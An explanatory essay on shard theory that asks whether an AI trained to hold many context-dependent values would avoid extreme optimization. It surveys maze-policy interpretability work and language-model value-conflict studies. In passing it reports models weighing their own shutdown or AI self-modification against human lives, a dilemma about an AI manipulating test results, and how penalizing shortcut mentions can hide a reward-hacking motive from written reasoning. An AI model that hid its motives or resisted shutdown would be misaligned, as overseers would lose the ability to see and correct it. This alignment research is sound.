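# Shard theory and moderation: would an AI with many competing values avoid extreme behaviour?

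## Shard theory and the argument that many values make an agent moderate

Shard theory is an account of how a system that learns from rewards develops values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, worked it out in 2022 with a few collaborators. They propose that such a system, whether a person or an artificial agent, ends up with many values, called shards, each of which influences decisions in some situations but not in others.

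An older worry in AI safety is that a very capable machine with one objective, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world, would turn everything it could reach to that end because it valued nothing else. Some people draw a more optimistic conclusion from shard theory. If trained agents do not have a single objective, an agent that cares about a few dozen things might do tolerably well by most of them and push none to an extreme. This view has some appeal because people have many values and most people are not fanatics.

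### Rewards, policies and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and a training process adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on how an agent might select its own goals, lists the standard parts of such a problem: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. After each step the training setup issues a numerical reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In a maze game, the state might be the wall layout and a mouse's position, the actions the mouse's possible moves, and the reward 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.

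The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts. It takes in a situation and gives back an action, or a probability for each action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, written θ. One of the simplest training methods, REINFORCE, makes this change after an action *a* in a state *s*:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the step. A large reward produces a large step towards repeating the action. Practical methods compare the reward with what the agent usually gets, but they keep this general form. R is only a multiplier applied from outside the network.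 The update strengthens whatever computations inside the network produced the action, and nothing in it adds a goal of getting more R.

A capable agent also has a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what causes what. It can learn much of this model just by predicting the next sensation, or the next word of a text, and correcting itself when it is wrong. It can then use the model to plan, by imagining several courses of action and comparing their predicted results.

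A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, on one fixed scale that does not change with the situation. An expected-utility maximizer rates each action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, adding up the products, and picking the action with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

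Reward and utility are different things, though much writing about AI risk has confused them. A reward is part of the trainer's method for shaping the agent. A utility function, if the agent has one at all, describes what the agent aims for in its choices, which may be quite different from the reward.

A proxy that tracks something well in ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it when someone tries hard to maximize the proxy. This hazard is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Pope gave an example in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Researchers trained a small classifier on 200 examples to judge whether a language model's text was positive or negative in tone. It worked well enough to steer the model towards cheerful writing. But Pope expects that anyone who searched all possible inputs for the one with the highest score would find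 nonsense.

The optimizer's curse is a statistical form of the same problem. Suppose a thousand options are equally good, and an agent's rating of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated option will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, compared with about 1.5 for ten options and nearly 4.9 for a million. The wider the search, the more error inflates the top rating, which is one reason a slightly wrong utility function looks more dangerous in a powerful maximizer than in a weak one.

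### How a juice-shard forms

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) wrote *Shard Theory*, a series of twelve posts, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. They start from human beings because they consider people the best available evidence about how a general intelligence acquires values. They assume that the cortex, which does most of the brain's learned thinking, starts out close to random and learns by predicting its own inputs, and that simple hardwired circuits elsewhere in the brain deliver rewards. Critics dispute how close to random the cortex starts, since many human attitudes are partly heritable. The dispute matters less for artificial networks, whose designers usually do start them from random numbers.

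Shard theory's standard example is a baby who comes to value juice. The baby waves its arms about, a pouch of juice ends up at its mouth, and the sugar on its tongue sets off a reward. The reward strengthens the computations that were running shortly before. The process that determines which computations to strengthen, called credit assignment, is crude. David Udell, who tells the same story about a lollipop in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), suggests that the brain might just strengthen everything new that ran in the last thirty seconds. Some of those computations will have produced random twitches, and these gain little because they don't reliably lead to sugar again. Something like "when a pouch is in the middle of the visual field, grab" does, so it grows stronger each time. At this stage it is a reflex, and it would be an overstatement to say that the baby wants juice.

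Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, and it comes to represent the pouch as an object that still exists when out of sight. A computation that responds to the idea of juice nearby leads to sugar more often than one that responds only to a shape in view, so training favours it. The reflex becomes linked to a concept in the world model, and the baby can now turn round for a pouch it cannot see.

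The baby next learns to plan. It imagines crawling to the kitchen, its world model predicts juice there, and the prediction activates the juice computations, which make the baby more likely to carry out the plan. Shard theorists call this influence a bid. The juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice and may bid against plans that do not. "Bid" is a metaphor, and the shard need not reason about anything. If remembering drinking juice has tipped past decisions towards juice, rewards will have strengthened that habit of recall, but they cannot have strengthened a trick that never occurred. Other shards bid at the same time for adults' attention or for toys, and the baby may waver between an interesting adult and a bottle.

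A shard is a set of computations in a trained agent that influences its decisions in certain contexts and was strengthened by past rewards in similar contexts. Nobody has yet defined shards precisely enough to identify one in a network. The context includes the agent's inputs and its internal state, so a thought can also activate a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), which briefly describes Pope and Turner's main essay, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Over time, these thoughts add up to an influence in favour of the friendship.

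The baby ends up valuing juice rather than the reward itself because a reward can strengthen only computations that are running. The computations that ran before the sugar arrived were about pouches and grabbing. None were about the brain's reward circuit, because a baby has no concept of it. Pope compares the reward to a chisel and the values to the statue it carves, which need not resemble the chisel.

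Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the distinction testable by calling an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would skip eating pizza and take the reward that normally follows it. Most people do not choose this way. Udell points out that people know heroin would powerfully activate their reward circuitry, but few take it because they can foresee what it would do to everything else they care about.

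In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, in which the agent does not plan by searching a learned model for high reward. A second limit is that a clever agent can form a concept of its own reward, even if a baby cannot. Critics reply that training on increasingly varied tasks will remove values that only roughly match the reward, since each fails on some task, and will favour agents that aim at the reward itself. If they are right, the variety of values that shard theory starts from could shrink during training.

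### The four premises

The step from this account of learning to the hope for moderate AI takes four premises.

1. Reinforcement learning leaves an agent with many values, each active in some contexts and not in others.
2. The shards that are active at a given moment jointly set what the agent does, and no single shard controls its behaviour in every context.
3. Behaviour that arises in this way is moderate. The agent settles for results that are good enough by several of its values (economists call this satisficing) and does not sacrifice the rest to push one value as far as it will go.
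4. All this stays true as the agent becomes more capable and reflects on its own values.

This moderation argument is reconstructed from things that shard theorists and sympathetic readers have said in different places, and not all of the theory's founders would endorse it. Stating it in this form is still useful because some of its premises are much stronger than others.

The argument that an agent will form many values starts from the fact that a reward arrives together with many features of the situation. A child's lollipop, for example, comes with a bright red disk, a parent, a kitchen and perhaps the crying that brought the parent in. Credit assignment does not separate these features, so, on Udell's account, every feature that the learner can represent and that helps bring in further reward gains some strength as a value. Udell expects this especially in young and unsophisticated learners,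 and treats as a separate question what happens later, when the shards are complex enough to affect one another's chances of reward.

Pope's best example of joint and shifting control is that some people hide Oreos so that they will not eat them. An agent with one fixed utility for Oreos and another for fitness would have no reason to do this, because it would weigh the two and decide whether to eat. The behaviour makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise inactive, and if other shards, active during calm reflection, influence the person to keep the Oreos out of sight. The example supports premise 2 because neither influence governs every situation. But it also poses a difficulty for the premise, because the shards active during reflection influence which shards will be active later.

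Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a related difficulty. He is a vegan, so an abstract moral view determines what he orders from any menu. Pope replied that this is unusual and attributed it to a learned preference for consistency in one's beliefs. That is a fair point about people, but Pope thereby concedes that a sufficiently abstract value can affect decisions in a great many contexts, and an advanced AI might well be more consistent than most people.

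The argument depends most on premise 3, which has little support. Pope observes that people value many different things and gradually stop caring about getting more of any one of them, so no simple pattern, copied across the whole universe, would satisfy them. Such diminishing returns would make an agent moderate. But Pope derives the observation from shard theory and intuitions about current neural networks, and having many values does not guarantee diminishing returns. For example, an agent might have two values whose bids add up, with each extra hour spent on either bringing the same benefit as the hour before. If it picks the plan with the highest total, it will spend all its hours on whichever value brings slightly more benefit per hour.

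*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) seems to offer more support. Turner describes a person's liking for candy as thousands of small rules. One sets "obtain candy" as a subgoal when the person is hungry and candy seems to be within reach, and another makes the person salivate on hearing the word. The person would still value candy without the salivation rule. There is also very probably no score in the person's brain whose highest possible value would correspond to having lots of candy. Turner concludes that values steer an agent's search for good plans, but that the search does not aim to activate those values as strongly as possible.

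Suppose one child cares about working hard, and another cares about his mother's judgement that he is working hard. The second child has a motive to look for any plan, however perverse, that would win her approval. The first does not, and if he can think about his own thinking, he will even avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead him, because being misled would get less work done. For the same reason, Turner argues, a reflective agent would avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse. It might overrate a plan by accident, but it would not search for the plans it overrates most.

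If this is right, an agent made of shards is largely safe from Goodhart's problem with regard to its own values, but it isn't necessarily moderate. Turner's running example is an AI that makes a great many diamonds, and such an agent can be clear-headed about diamonds and still convert far too much of the world into them. Turner also says that a superintelligent agent that mainly valued things like paperclips, did not care about people and optimized the future hard would kill everyone. The essay therefore supports the claim that shards need not be perfect, but the claim that they restrain one another needs a further argument about how their bids combine.

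The founders disagree about premise 4. Pope once thought that shards would eventually make every trade that benefits them all, which would bring the agent close to expected-utility maximization. By 2023 Pope had come to doubt this, because an agent would have to predict every context it will ever meet in order to weigh contextual influences correctly, and Pope suspects that the computation grows exponentially. Pope therefore describes human values as "negotiated coalitions" with no single final objective. Turner expects, contrary to premise 4, that a wide range of shard-based minds will settle into expected-utility optimizers, mainly because shards that interfere with one another all end up worse off. This does not alarm Turner, since the shards would bid against any utility function with foreseeably absurd results.

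Udell is hopeful for a different reason, and treats the larger shards as parties to a negotiation. If training instils some human values in an AI alongside many alien ones, Udell argues, the human values will win a share of the outcome, and even a small share of humanity's possible future is a great deal. This argument needs the human values to have some influence in the negotiation, but it doesn't need the AI to be moderate. Udell accepts that perfect negotiation among shards would look much like maximizing one blended utility function.

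*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines an argument from outside shard theory that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility, because others could exploit them if they did not. If the argument works, it applies equally to an agent with many shards.

Two objections to the moderation argument therefore need the closest attention. First, some shards may be agentic, meaning that they pursue their goals strategically across many contexts, while others work as reflexes. An agentic shard could keep the agent out of situations that activate the other shards until it controls nearly everything the agent does. Second, the shards could merge, without any one of them taking control, into a coherent optimizer that pursues a single utility function as relentlessly as the paperclip machine pursues paperclips.

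## Whether trained networks contain several context-dependent goals

The first premise of the moderation argument is that training produces many context-dependent values. This is probably the easiest of the four premises to test, because it concerns networks that already exist. But a test must distinguish shards from other things that make behaviour vary, and shard theory did not provide a way to do this. Lawrence Chan, a researcher somewhat sympathetic to the theory, complained in December 2022 that it had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Chan was unsure how to identify shards even by introspection.

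### What would count as finding a shard

The loose definition of a shard covers even a baby's reflex to grab a pouch in front of it. But the premise is about values, and it would be odd to call a reflex a value. The usual test for telling them apart is to change the circumstances and see whether the agent finds another way to get the same result, as the baby does when it turns around to reach a pouch behind it.

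Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, make this idea more precise for large language models (LLMs), using criteria drawn largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman. They count an internal state as a goal if it is present before the action starts, persists during the action, and can lead to different actions in different surroundings, which a reflex cannot do.

Shards also differ from subagents. Some older theories treat the mind as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and plans. A shard may be inactive most of the time and need not plan at all. Supporters of the theory do not entirely agree about this. Garrett Baker tried to quantify shards in a forum post, *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*. When a commenter asked whether shards should be reasonably farsighted expected-utility maximizers, Baker answered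 that basically they should. The question was reasonable because, if a shard can want anything at any moment, one can explain every behaviour by saying that some shard bid for it.

Baker guards against such empty explanations mainly with a test. Suppose an agent looks for cheese in a maze, and someone proposes that it has one shard for going to the cheese and another for going to the upper right corner, and that the context, here the distance to the cheese, sets how strongly each shard bids. The proposal fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the function does not compress the observations, for instance because it merely lists the agent's move in every possible situation, since a long enough list would fit any behaviour.

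This test excludes mere inconsistency well. If an agent's choices depend on chance or on the placing of a comma, no short function will predict them. But an agent with only one goal could pass. Someone who takes an umbrella only on wet days behaves differently in different contexts, and a very short rule predicts their behaviour, yet they want to stay dry every day. Supporting the premise therefore also requires showing that a model with several contextual values predicts behaviour better than a model with one fixed set of preferences. Few experiments have compared the two.

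The difficulty extends beyond shard theory. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and recommends examining their internal workings as well as their behaviour. It studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a target. The model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) contained a rough map of its own position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map, which is useful evidence that it was aiming for a destination. The model also coped with tasks that had more than one goal, but those goals came from the task, and the premise is about values that training leaves in the agent.

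### The cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, ran an experiment much like the one Baker described, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that other researchers had trained. It has 3.5 million parameters, receives a picture of a maze, and at each step moves in one of four directions or stays put. It was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 whenever it reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore led to nearly the same rewards, so credit assignment had little basis for distinguishing between them.

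After training, the network was tested in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some it went to the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right, and in a few it reached neither. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the region used in training and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. A simple statistical model was 82.4% accurate using only three facts about each maze: the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

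By Baker's standard, the three numbers compress very well and predict moderately well. They replace a list of thousands of mazes, but they remove only a little over a third of the constant guess's errors. The pattern also fits shard theory's expectation that a value is most active in situations like those that led to past rewards. The best single predictor was the distance between the cheese and its old region, which alone gave 77.5% accuracy.

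The straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three because it helped to predict the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps. An agent with one fixed utility function, weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it, should respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the sight of nearby cheese activates the pursuit of cheese. They found much the same pattern in over a dozen networks trained with cheese regions of other sizes. A more mundane explanation is that the network is poor at working out path lengths and uses the straight-line distance as a rough guide. In that case it could have a single set of preferences and pursue them clumsily. The behavioural data alone do not seem to show which explanation is right.

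Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations about halfway through, which form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the network's choices, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

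They could also redirect the network by editing its activations. Setting one of the 32,768 to a high value often sent the network past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the average probability that the network gave to each step towards the chosen square. On 13×13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

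The best evidence for two separate goals comes from another kind of edit. Mini and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when they put cheese into a maze, and subtracted that difference, the "cheese vector", while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. They constructed a similar vector for the top right corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. Making both edits at once produced both effects, although they had expected some interference. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it seek the corner less.

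From this, Mini and colleagues infer that the network pursues multiple context-dependent goals and represents them in a redundant and distributed way. The first inference seems fair, though only for two goals. The second is more doubtful, because the eleven channels hold the location of the cheese, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. Changing that location can redirect the network but reveals little about why it seeks the cheese. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The mechanism that makes the network head for the cheese's location is presumably in later layers, and they did not trace it.

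Turner later recalled turning from theory to experiments partly because of an unconfirmed suspicion that real-world systems develop multiple situational shards. The maze study supplied evidence for this only afterwards, so the essays of 2022 rested on a premise with very little experimental support. The study's small network with two goals shows that something like a shard can form, but it is weak evidence that a much larger system will have dozens.

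### Forcing language models to choose

Language models are closer to the systems that people worry about, but researchers can't test their goals by placing cheese in front of them. Researchers instead present a dilemma in which two values support different answers and record which answer the model chooses.

Companies train their models on written principles that can conflict, which gives some reason to expect a model to have several values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting asks for a punchy paragraph, without caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests. Where the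 principles gave no clear guidance, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. This suggests that training can instil several values without settling how to trade them off. But the study compares different models, whereas the premise concerns the goals within a single model.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put 3,000 dilemmas to more than twenty models and ranked each model's values. In a typical dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and these wins were used to rank sixteen values, much as chess results are used to rank players.

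The models' choices in the dilemmas did not match their stated priorities. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, privacy ranked fourteenth of sixteen values for both models, but it ranked first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two full rankings was slightly negative for each model. The rankings from the dilemmas were fairly stable across five common settings, with agreement of 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Claude on a scale where 1 is perfect. They depended more on who was affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked about seven places higher when the action affected people than when it affected other AI systems, and truthfulness ranked nearly four places lower.

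These shifts are compatible with a single set of preferences, since an agent can consistently care more about justice for people than about justice for software. A better test keeps the options the same and changes only the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collecting over 1.2 million choices. The models had to choose between the same pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no writing task. The fifty outcomes included averting a death in a given region, gaining or owing a sum of money, and preventing the model's own shutdown.

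Each model ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in any two. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. The sum of money that a model in effect treated as equal to one human life was, at the median, nearly twice as large in the context where it was highest as in the one where it was lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could be averted. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

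Trhlik and colleagues also checked that this was more than noise, using a companion experiment in which the models compared countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in only 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of the model's output in 8 of 150. Inconsistency alone would not produce this difference. The results are also hard to reconcile with describing a model by one utility function over outcomes, as earlier studies had done, because the outcomes on offer were identical across tasks.

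But a single goal could still produce these different choices. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. A model whose only goal was to write what its user wanted would presumably choose differently for Reddit than for a schoolteacher.

The same doubt applies to the larger shifts that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,440 questions built around the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Some questions gave the model a role, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, a role that supported the value raised its score above the neutral level, and a role that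 opposed the value lowered it. The team also told two of the models to live by a single supreme principle, and each put the chosen value first every time, even when it was power or pleasure. These results are mainly evidence that the models can play a role when asked.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' other results are more informative. Some prompts demanded an immediate and binding choice without suggesting which value to favour. All ten models then gave security higher priority and pleasure lower priority, so context seems able to reorder a model's priorities without specifying the new order. The researchers also invited the models to criticise each value. All ten readily criticised power, tradition and four others, but none turned against independence of thought or concern for everyone's welfare. These two values look more like Filan's veganism than like values that only certain contexts activate.

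### Inside language models

Behaviour leaves it unclear whether a model has several values or one general aim of suiting the user, but its internal activations might help distinguish the two. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded the activations of three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, while the models played 275 characters such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. The characters' activations differed most along a direction running from the models' default role as a helpful assistant to fantastical figures. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Limiting how far the activations could move from that end cut the rate of harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit role-play by nearly 60%, with no loss on standard tests of ability.

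Position along this axis depends on context. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and discussions of the AI's own nature moved them away. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. In Qwen 3 32B, a reply's position also correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. These results are close to what Baker asked for, since they show a consistent function from contexts to an internal state that helps predict behaviour.

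But the internal state is not a goal. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, yet they behaved very differently. A persona also affects everything a model does at a given moment, whereas several shards should be able to influence behaviour in different directions at once.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come nearer to competing values. They asked whether conflicts between different pairs of values, such as honesty against helpfulness or privacy against autonomy, depend on the same thing inside a model. In the simplest version of their method, each value *i* has a fixed number λᵢ, and one further number *z* comes from the model's activations on the request in question. The predicted advantage of value *i* over value *j* is then

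advantage of i over j = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

Che and Wu estimated the λs from some pairs of values and used them to predict the outcome for pairs they had left out. This partly worked, which it should not have done if each conflict had its own separate machinery. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score in five small models was between 0.69 and 0.81. The method could also change behaviour. In one model, pushing the activations from one side to the other along a predicted direction moved the trade-off by an average of 43 points, compared with 59 for a direction Che and Wu fitted to the pair itself and 3 for a random one.

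The method worked best when one of the two values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well when both were protective, such as honesty and the user's wellbeing. Much of the conflict among the ten values studied plausibly comes down to how far the model leans towards giving people what they ask for. That leaning still varies from request to request, because *z* does, but the ten named values don't establish that the model has ten shards.

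None of this establishes that language models have goals in the stricter sense. Sen Sharma and colleagues make the best case that they do, based on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it programming tasks with two to four steps and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to the current word) whose output indicated what the model would do next. Three tokens before the model began a step, a description generated from these heads matched the step more than 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in about 87% of cases, using different code. So the internal state came before the action and could lead to different actions in different surroundings, which a reflex could not do.

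The goal also lasted while the model carried out the step. The model kept rereading its instructions, comparing them with the code so far, and working out again what remained to be done, rather than carrying the goal from one word to the next. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger group of 250 heads read in the instructions, the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time. Its goals therefore depended heavily on context, as shard theory expects, but the user had supplied them. A model might pursue thousands of different goals in this way even if training had given it only one lasting disposition, to do what the text in front of it calls for.

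According to the premise, this variety comes from reinforcement learning, but it may instead come from an earlier stage, in which language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text by people with very different values. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions of variation in a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the shifts they measured come mainly from the earlier stage. If so, the results support shard theory's account of learning less than they first appear to. The moderation argument might still work without that account, since it depends on the values being present and not much on how they arose. But there would then have to be some other reason to expect further reinforcement learning to preserve them.

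### Motives in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it to see whether a model hesitates between competing values may be a simpler way of finding them. A forum post, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, suggests that such reasoning gives an imperfect but much better view of how models think, and that it is time to re-evaluate the theory. One commenter agrees that shards describe current language models fairly well but expects the description to fail as models become more intelligent. Neither the post nor the comment examines any actual reasoning, and there are reasons to be cautious about what it would show.

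Training could change what a model writes without changing what it does. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and someone reading only the text could not tell which had happened. The model may therefore still have a motive that no longer appears in its reasoning.

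The opposite error is also possible, because a model may write about a conflict that has little to do with its choice. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, the style of reasoning changed with the writing task. Models writing a news article settled on an option about halfway through their reasoning, while models writing a video script or given no writing task waited until the last third. Models with no writing task also hedged the most. Some of what looks like a struggle between values may therefore be a convention of the kind of text the model is producing.

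Two further results suggest that written deliberation often makes little difference. Chiu and colleagues varied how much three models could reason and found that their priorities barely changed. Che and Wu could partly predict which of two values would prevail from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. With some training examples from the same pair of values, their predictions scored between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with about 0.7 for a program given only the words of the prompt. Their models were small and did not write long deliberations, so this result may not carry over to models that do. Still, written reasoning seems more useful for suggesting which values to look for than for counting them.

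### Several goals or one

There is now strong evidence that trained networks systematically behave as if their priorities depended on context, and researchers can partly trace this behaviour to internal causes. The evidence that they have several goals is much weaker. The maze network probably has two, and it is the only case here in which training produced both goals and researchers could strengthen or weaken each separately. For language models, a single disposition to fit in with the request, together with a fairly stable ranking of outcomes, would explain a large part of the experimental results. The shifts under pressure are harder to explain this way, but the evidence for them is purely behavioural.

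A better experiment would give a language model a choice like the fork in the maze, in a long task where two values from training lead to different results and nothing indicates which the user would prefer. The task should also include obstacles, because a model that has a goal ought to look for another route when blocked. The coding models that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied did not reliably do this. The leading models of late 2026 would be better subjects because they are far more persistent, but outsiders cannot inspect their activations, so the developers would have to run that part of the experiment.

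Until someone does this, the moderation argument can rely only on a weak form of the premise, which is that many influences affect what a trained network does and different ones matter in different contexts. It remains open whether an advanced system would lastingly care about many things, as people do.

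## How competing shards settle on one action

An agent can carry out only one plan at a time, however many influences act on its decisions. The second premise of the moderation argument is that the active shards jointly determine what the agent does, and that no single shard controls its behaviour in every context. Whether this is true depends on the details of how the agent gets from several bids to one action, which shard theory describes only in outline.

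### One round of bidding

Shards bid when the context activates them. For example, seeing a bottle beside a friendly adult activates a baby's juice-shard and attention-shard. Their bids influence the baby's planning rather than moving its arm directly, and they can also affect how long the baby thinks about something. The planner then produces one plan, the baby acts, and any reward that follows changes how strongly the shards bid next time.

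Reward also shapes the planner. A baby who keeps wavering may end up with neither the juice nor the adult's attention, so training should favour ways of planning that stick to one option. Shard theorists therefore expect an agent's plans to become more coherent over time. But a coherent plan need not reflect both shards. A planner that always followed the juice-shard would end the wavering just as well as one that balanced the two.

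The theory does not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or what rule combines the bids into a decision. A bid might be a number attached to a plan, a change in the plan's probability, or a thought that comes to mind at the right moment.

Neural networks suggest one possible rule. The last layer of a typical policy network adds up many contributions to give each action *i* a score *sᵢ*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

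probability of action i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

On this reading, a shard is a set of computations that raises the scores of some actions and lowers those of others. This is a reasonable first guess, but earlier layers may already have combined the shards' influences in a more complicated way, and a plan usually involves many actions.

Animal brains suggest a different rule. On one account of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate brain regions specialize in behaviours such as fleeing, mating and tracking prey. Each sends a signal whose strength reflects how valuable its behaviour would be at that moment. A structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through and keeps the other behaviours switched off. This makes sense for a lamprey, which can't flee and mate at the same time, but the second-strongest signal then has no effect on what the fish does.

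### Two doughnuts and a mirror

In *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, Baker imagines an agent with one shard that favours eating doughnuts and another that favours being thin. The strength of each shard's bid depends on what the agent believes is nearby:

| Context | Doughnut-shard | Thinness-shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in this room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
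| Mirror in this room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is in a room with a doughnut and a mirror, and knows there is another doughnut next door. Three rows of the table apply at once. Baker considers two ways of combining each shard's numbers. If the agent adds them, the doughnut-shard bids 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 and the thinness-shard bids 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. If it multiplies them, the bids are 10 × 5 × 1 = 50 and 1 × 1 × 10 = 10.

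These totals measure how strongly each shard bids, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing between eating the doughnut and leaving it. It could choose each option with a probability proportional to the bid for it, apply softmax to the bids, or simply follow the stronger one. The chance that it eats the doughnut is then:

| Rule for choosing | Bids added (16 to 12) | Bids multiplied (50 to 10) |
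|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the bids | 57% | 83% |
| Softmax | 98% | almost 100% |
| Stronger bid wins | 100% | 100% |

So in the table's different cells, the same two shards in the same room can share control almost equally or leave the thinness-shard with no influence.

The 98% that softmax gives the added bids depends on a unit of measurement that nobody has defined. Softmax responds to the difference between two bids, and a difference of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1. If Baker had written every number in the table a tenth as large, softmax would give the added bids only 60%, while proportional choice would still give them 57%. Engineers can adjust this unit with a setting called the temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax is applied. Many language models choose each word this way, and at a temperature near zero they almost always pick the likeliest one. How decisively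 one influence beats another may thus depend partly on a setting outside the network.

Adding inside a network can also be equivalent to multiplying bids. Suppose each context contributes the logarithm of Baker's number to an action's score. If the network adds these contributions and applies softmax, the chance of eating the doughnut is exactly 83%, the same as with multiplied bids and proportional choice. Someone who looked inside the network and saw only addition might wrongly conclude that the influences combine in the gentler, additive way.

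Baker also raises a problem with overlapping contexts. Once there is a doughnut in the room, a second one next door may add less than its full 5 to the bid, because it adds little information about which actions will bring reward. Baker suspects that such a discount exists but does not know how to calculate it. If the doughnut next door adds nothing in this example, the bids tie at 11 when added and at 10 when multiplied, so the doughnut-shard's whole lead comes from the doughnut that the agent cannot see.

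Counting everything in full can even reverse the result. With a second doughnut next door and a second mirror in the room, the thinness-shard leads 23 to 22 if the agent adds the numbers, but the doughnut-shard leads 250 to 100 if it multiplies them.

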